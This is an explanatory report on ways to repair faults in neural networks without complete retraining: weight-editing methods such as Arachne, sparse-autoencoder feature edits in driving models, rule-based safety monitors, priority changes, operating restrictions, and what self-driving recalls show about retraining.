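Researchers have also tried to repair networks by editing a few weights directly. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), an early method for image classifiers, considers only the weights leading into the final layer. It looks for those that had a large influence on the wrong answer and where a small change would reduce the error most.

The method then tries many combinations of new values for those weights and scores each combination as

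(images fixed + 1) / (error on the faulty images + 1) + (images kept right + 1) / (error on the correct images + 1)

The main comparison used 5 faulty images and 200 correct ones, so the numerator of the first fraction can reach only 6, while that of the second can reach 201. This strongly steers the search towards leaving correct answers unchanged.

In one test, a classifier was confusing two types of object in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Arachne corrected 44 percent of the misclassified images on average, compared with 75 percent for retraining. But Arachne corrected at least one image without causing errors on any of the 200 previously correct images in 80 percent of its runs, compared with 20 percent for retraining. In the corresponding test with a traffic-sign classifier, retraining did worse than Arachne on both measures.

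Sohn and colleagues conclude that retraining isn't guaranteed to remove the fault or preserve correct behaviour. They are right, but their comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage. They fine-tuned each network only briefly, on the same 205 or so images that Arachne used, and counted a run as unsuccessful if the network got even one previously correct image wrong. Retraining also improved the networks' overall accuracy more than Arachne did. They present patches as a stopgap until developers can retrain a network properly, and they don't expect patches to help if the network's design is unsuitable.

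A patch that reduces one kind of error can introduce another. When Arachne reduced the number of cats that a classifier mistook for dogs by 27.5 percent, the classifier began to mistake some dogs for cats. In a car, that might be a good trade if the new error is less dangerous, such as mistaking a post for a pedestrian rather than a pedestrian for a post. Shaw and colleagues describe a later method in which developers set a risk level for each kind of error in advance, so that the search repairs the most dangerous ones first. Another method, AdRep, reassesses which weights are suspect as the repair proceeds, because each change can create a new problem elsewhere.

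### Edits to driving models

By 2026, researchers were testing targeted repairs on path-planning models. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that translates a model's internal signals into a list of features, few of which are active at any moment. The researchers inserted it into an end-to-end model and switched off three features that seemed to promote risky progress. The driving score rose from 0.524 in the original model to 0.593 out of 1, and the score for driving in the correct direction rose from 0.894 to 0.965.

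The result shows that an end-to-end model can be improved without retraining it, although the autoencoder did need training. It does not show that engineers could reliably fix a particular fault this way. The three features were off in every scene, including any in which making progress was the right choice, and an average score can hide worse driving in those scenes.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) separately measures the failures a repair fixes and the safe behaviour it loses. The original driving model collided or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios and stayed safe in the rest. The paper's method edits the model's behaviour selectively, whereas the comparison method updates every weight through reinforcement learning. The paper reports that selective editing substantially improved safety where the car could still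 recover, and preserved safety and general driving performance where the original model had done well.

This is the right kind of test, but it contains only six safe scenarios for each unsafe one. The ratio is far higher on real roads, so new failures too rare to notice among 1,464 scenarios could still outweigh the repairs. The method also involves training, so it is better evidence that *complete* retraining is unnecessary than that training is unnecessary.

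### Rules and monitors around the network

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and add a component that overrides it. Shaw and colleagues describe a proposal for a safety layer with a second, independent planner. The layer checks whether the main planner's path is feasible. If it isn't, the car follows the last feasible path. In another proposal, a "supervisor" module compares the output of every other module with safety limits and triggers an emergency action if any output falls outside them.

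Such a rule is the natural repair for a missing check. An engineer can read it and test it separately. It should also remain in place when the network is next retrained, as should the new priority in Waymo's school-bus hotfix.

But a rule needs reliable input. To stop the Tesla in Palo Alto, Tesla could have added a rule against entering a junction when the light for the car's lane is red. The rule would need a detector that assigns each light to the correct lane. If the rule relied on the network's own perception of the lights, it might fail at the same moment as the network. A separate detector would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the network.

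A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. One that checks the planned path ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it would interrupt the car about every three hours of driving, which could be dangerous if each interruption is a hard stop. Falling back on an earlier path is also risky, because a pedestrian may have stepped into that path since the software approved it.

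### Changing priorities

If the fault lies in how competing factors interact, the repair may be to change their order of priority, which requires no retraining. Shaw and colleagues describe a method for systems in which separate features, such as keeping to the lane and avoiding pedestrians, compete for control in a fixed order. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the ones that work best, tries other orders until the failing scenarios pass.

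A modular planner's priorities are written down, so an engineer can change the weight on delay or risk in minutes, though testing the effects takes much longer. In an end-to-end model, the priorities are implicit in the training data or in the reward that the model learned to maximise. A developer can raise the penalty for crossing a red light, but must retrain the model before the new penalty affects its driving.

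### Restricting where the car drives

A developer that has no repair yet can narrow its cars' operating limits, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads and freeway construction. The great advantage is speed, because the developer can keep cars off a freeway without knowing why they enter closed lanes.

Restrictions work only as well as the developer can predict where the fault will appear. A map can exclude freeways completely, but it can't show every street that will flood in a storm. Waymo's cars kept entering water after the first restrictions. The fault also remains in the software. A permanent restriction may be acceptable for a rare condition, such as dense fog, but not for stopped school buses, which a city service will meet on almost any street.

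### Is complete retraining often the only remedy?

The claim is most plausible for an end-to-end model that misperceives a common type of scene. Such a model may have no separate object list to correct, a rule would need its own perception system, and a patch to a few weights could break other behaviour. Even then, the published experiments support continued training more than retraining from scratch. CorrectAD continued from existing weights, and Tesla could have done the same with its video of left turns. Starting from scratch makes most sense when the developer changes the network's design, or when repeated fine-tuning keeps causing regressions.

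Developers may still train from scratch regularly because they have accumulated a lot of new data. If a fault disappears in a release trained this way, fixing it did not necessarily require training from scratch.

Recalls are evidence against the broader claim, since the remedies have included adding hard road edges to a map, changing the order of priorities and limiting where cars may drive. But most of these repairs were to systems with at least some separate parts, so they don't show that such remedies would work as well for a car controlled by a single network.

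It is also unclear how many recall remedies involved retraining, because "software update" can mean a corrected line of code, a new threshold or an entirely new network. Waymo's better recognition of construction zones probably required new weights, but engineers could also have added a rule that infers a closed lane from a row of cones. The length of a repair is a rough clue to the method, since Cruise found, repaired and tested its bus-prediction fault in two days, which left little time to train a large network from scratch and check it for regressions. Waymo's repairs took longer, so their timing is a weaker clue.

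A company could state in its recall report which networks had new weights and whether training had started from the old ones, without revealing the data or the design. Regulators could then ask for regression tests that suit the repair, such as a narrow set for a changed road edge on a map and a much broader set for a retrained network.
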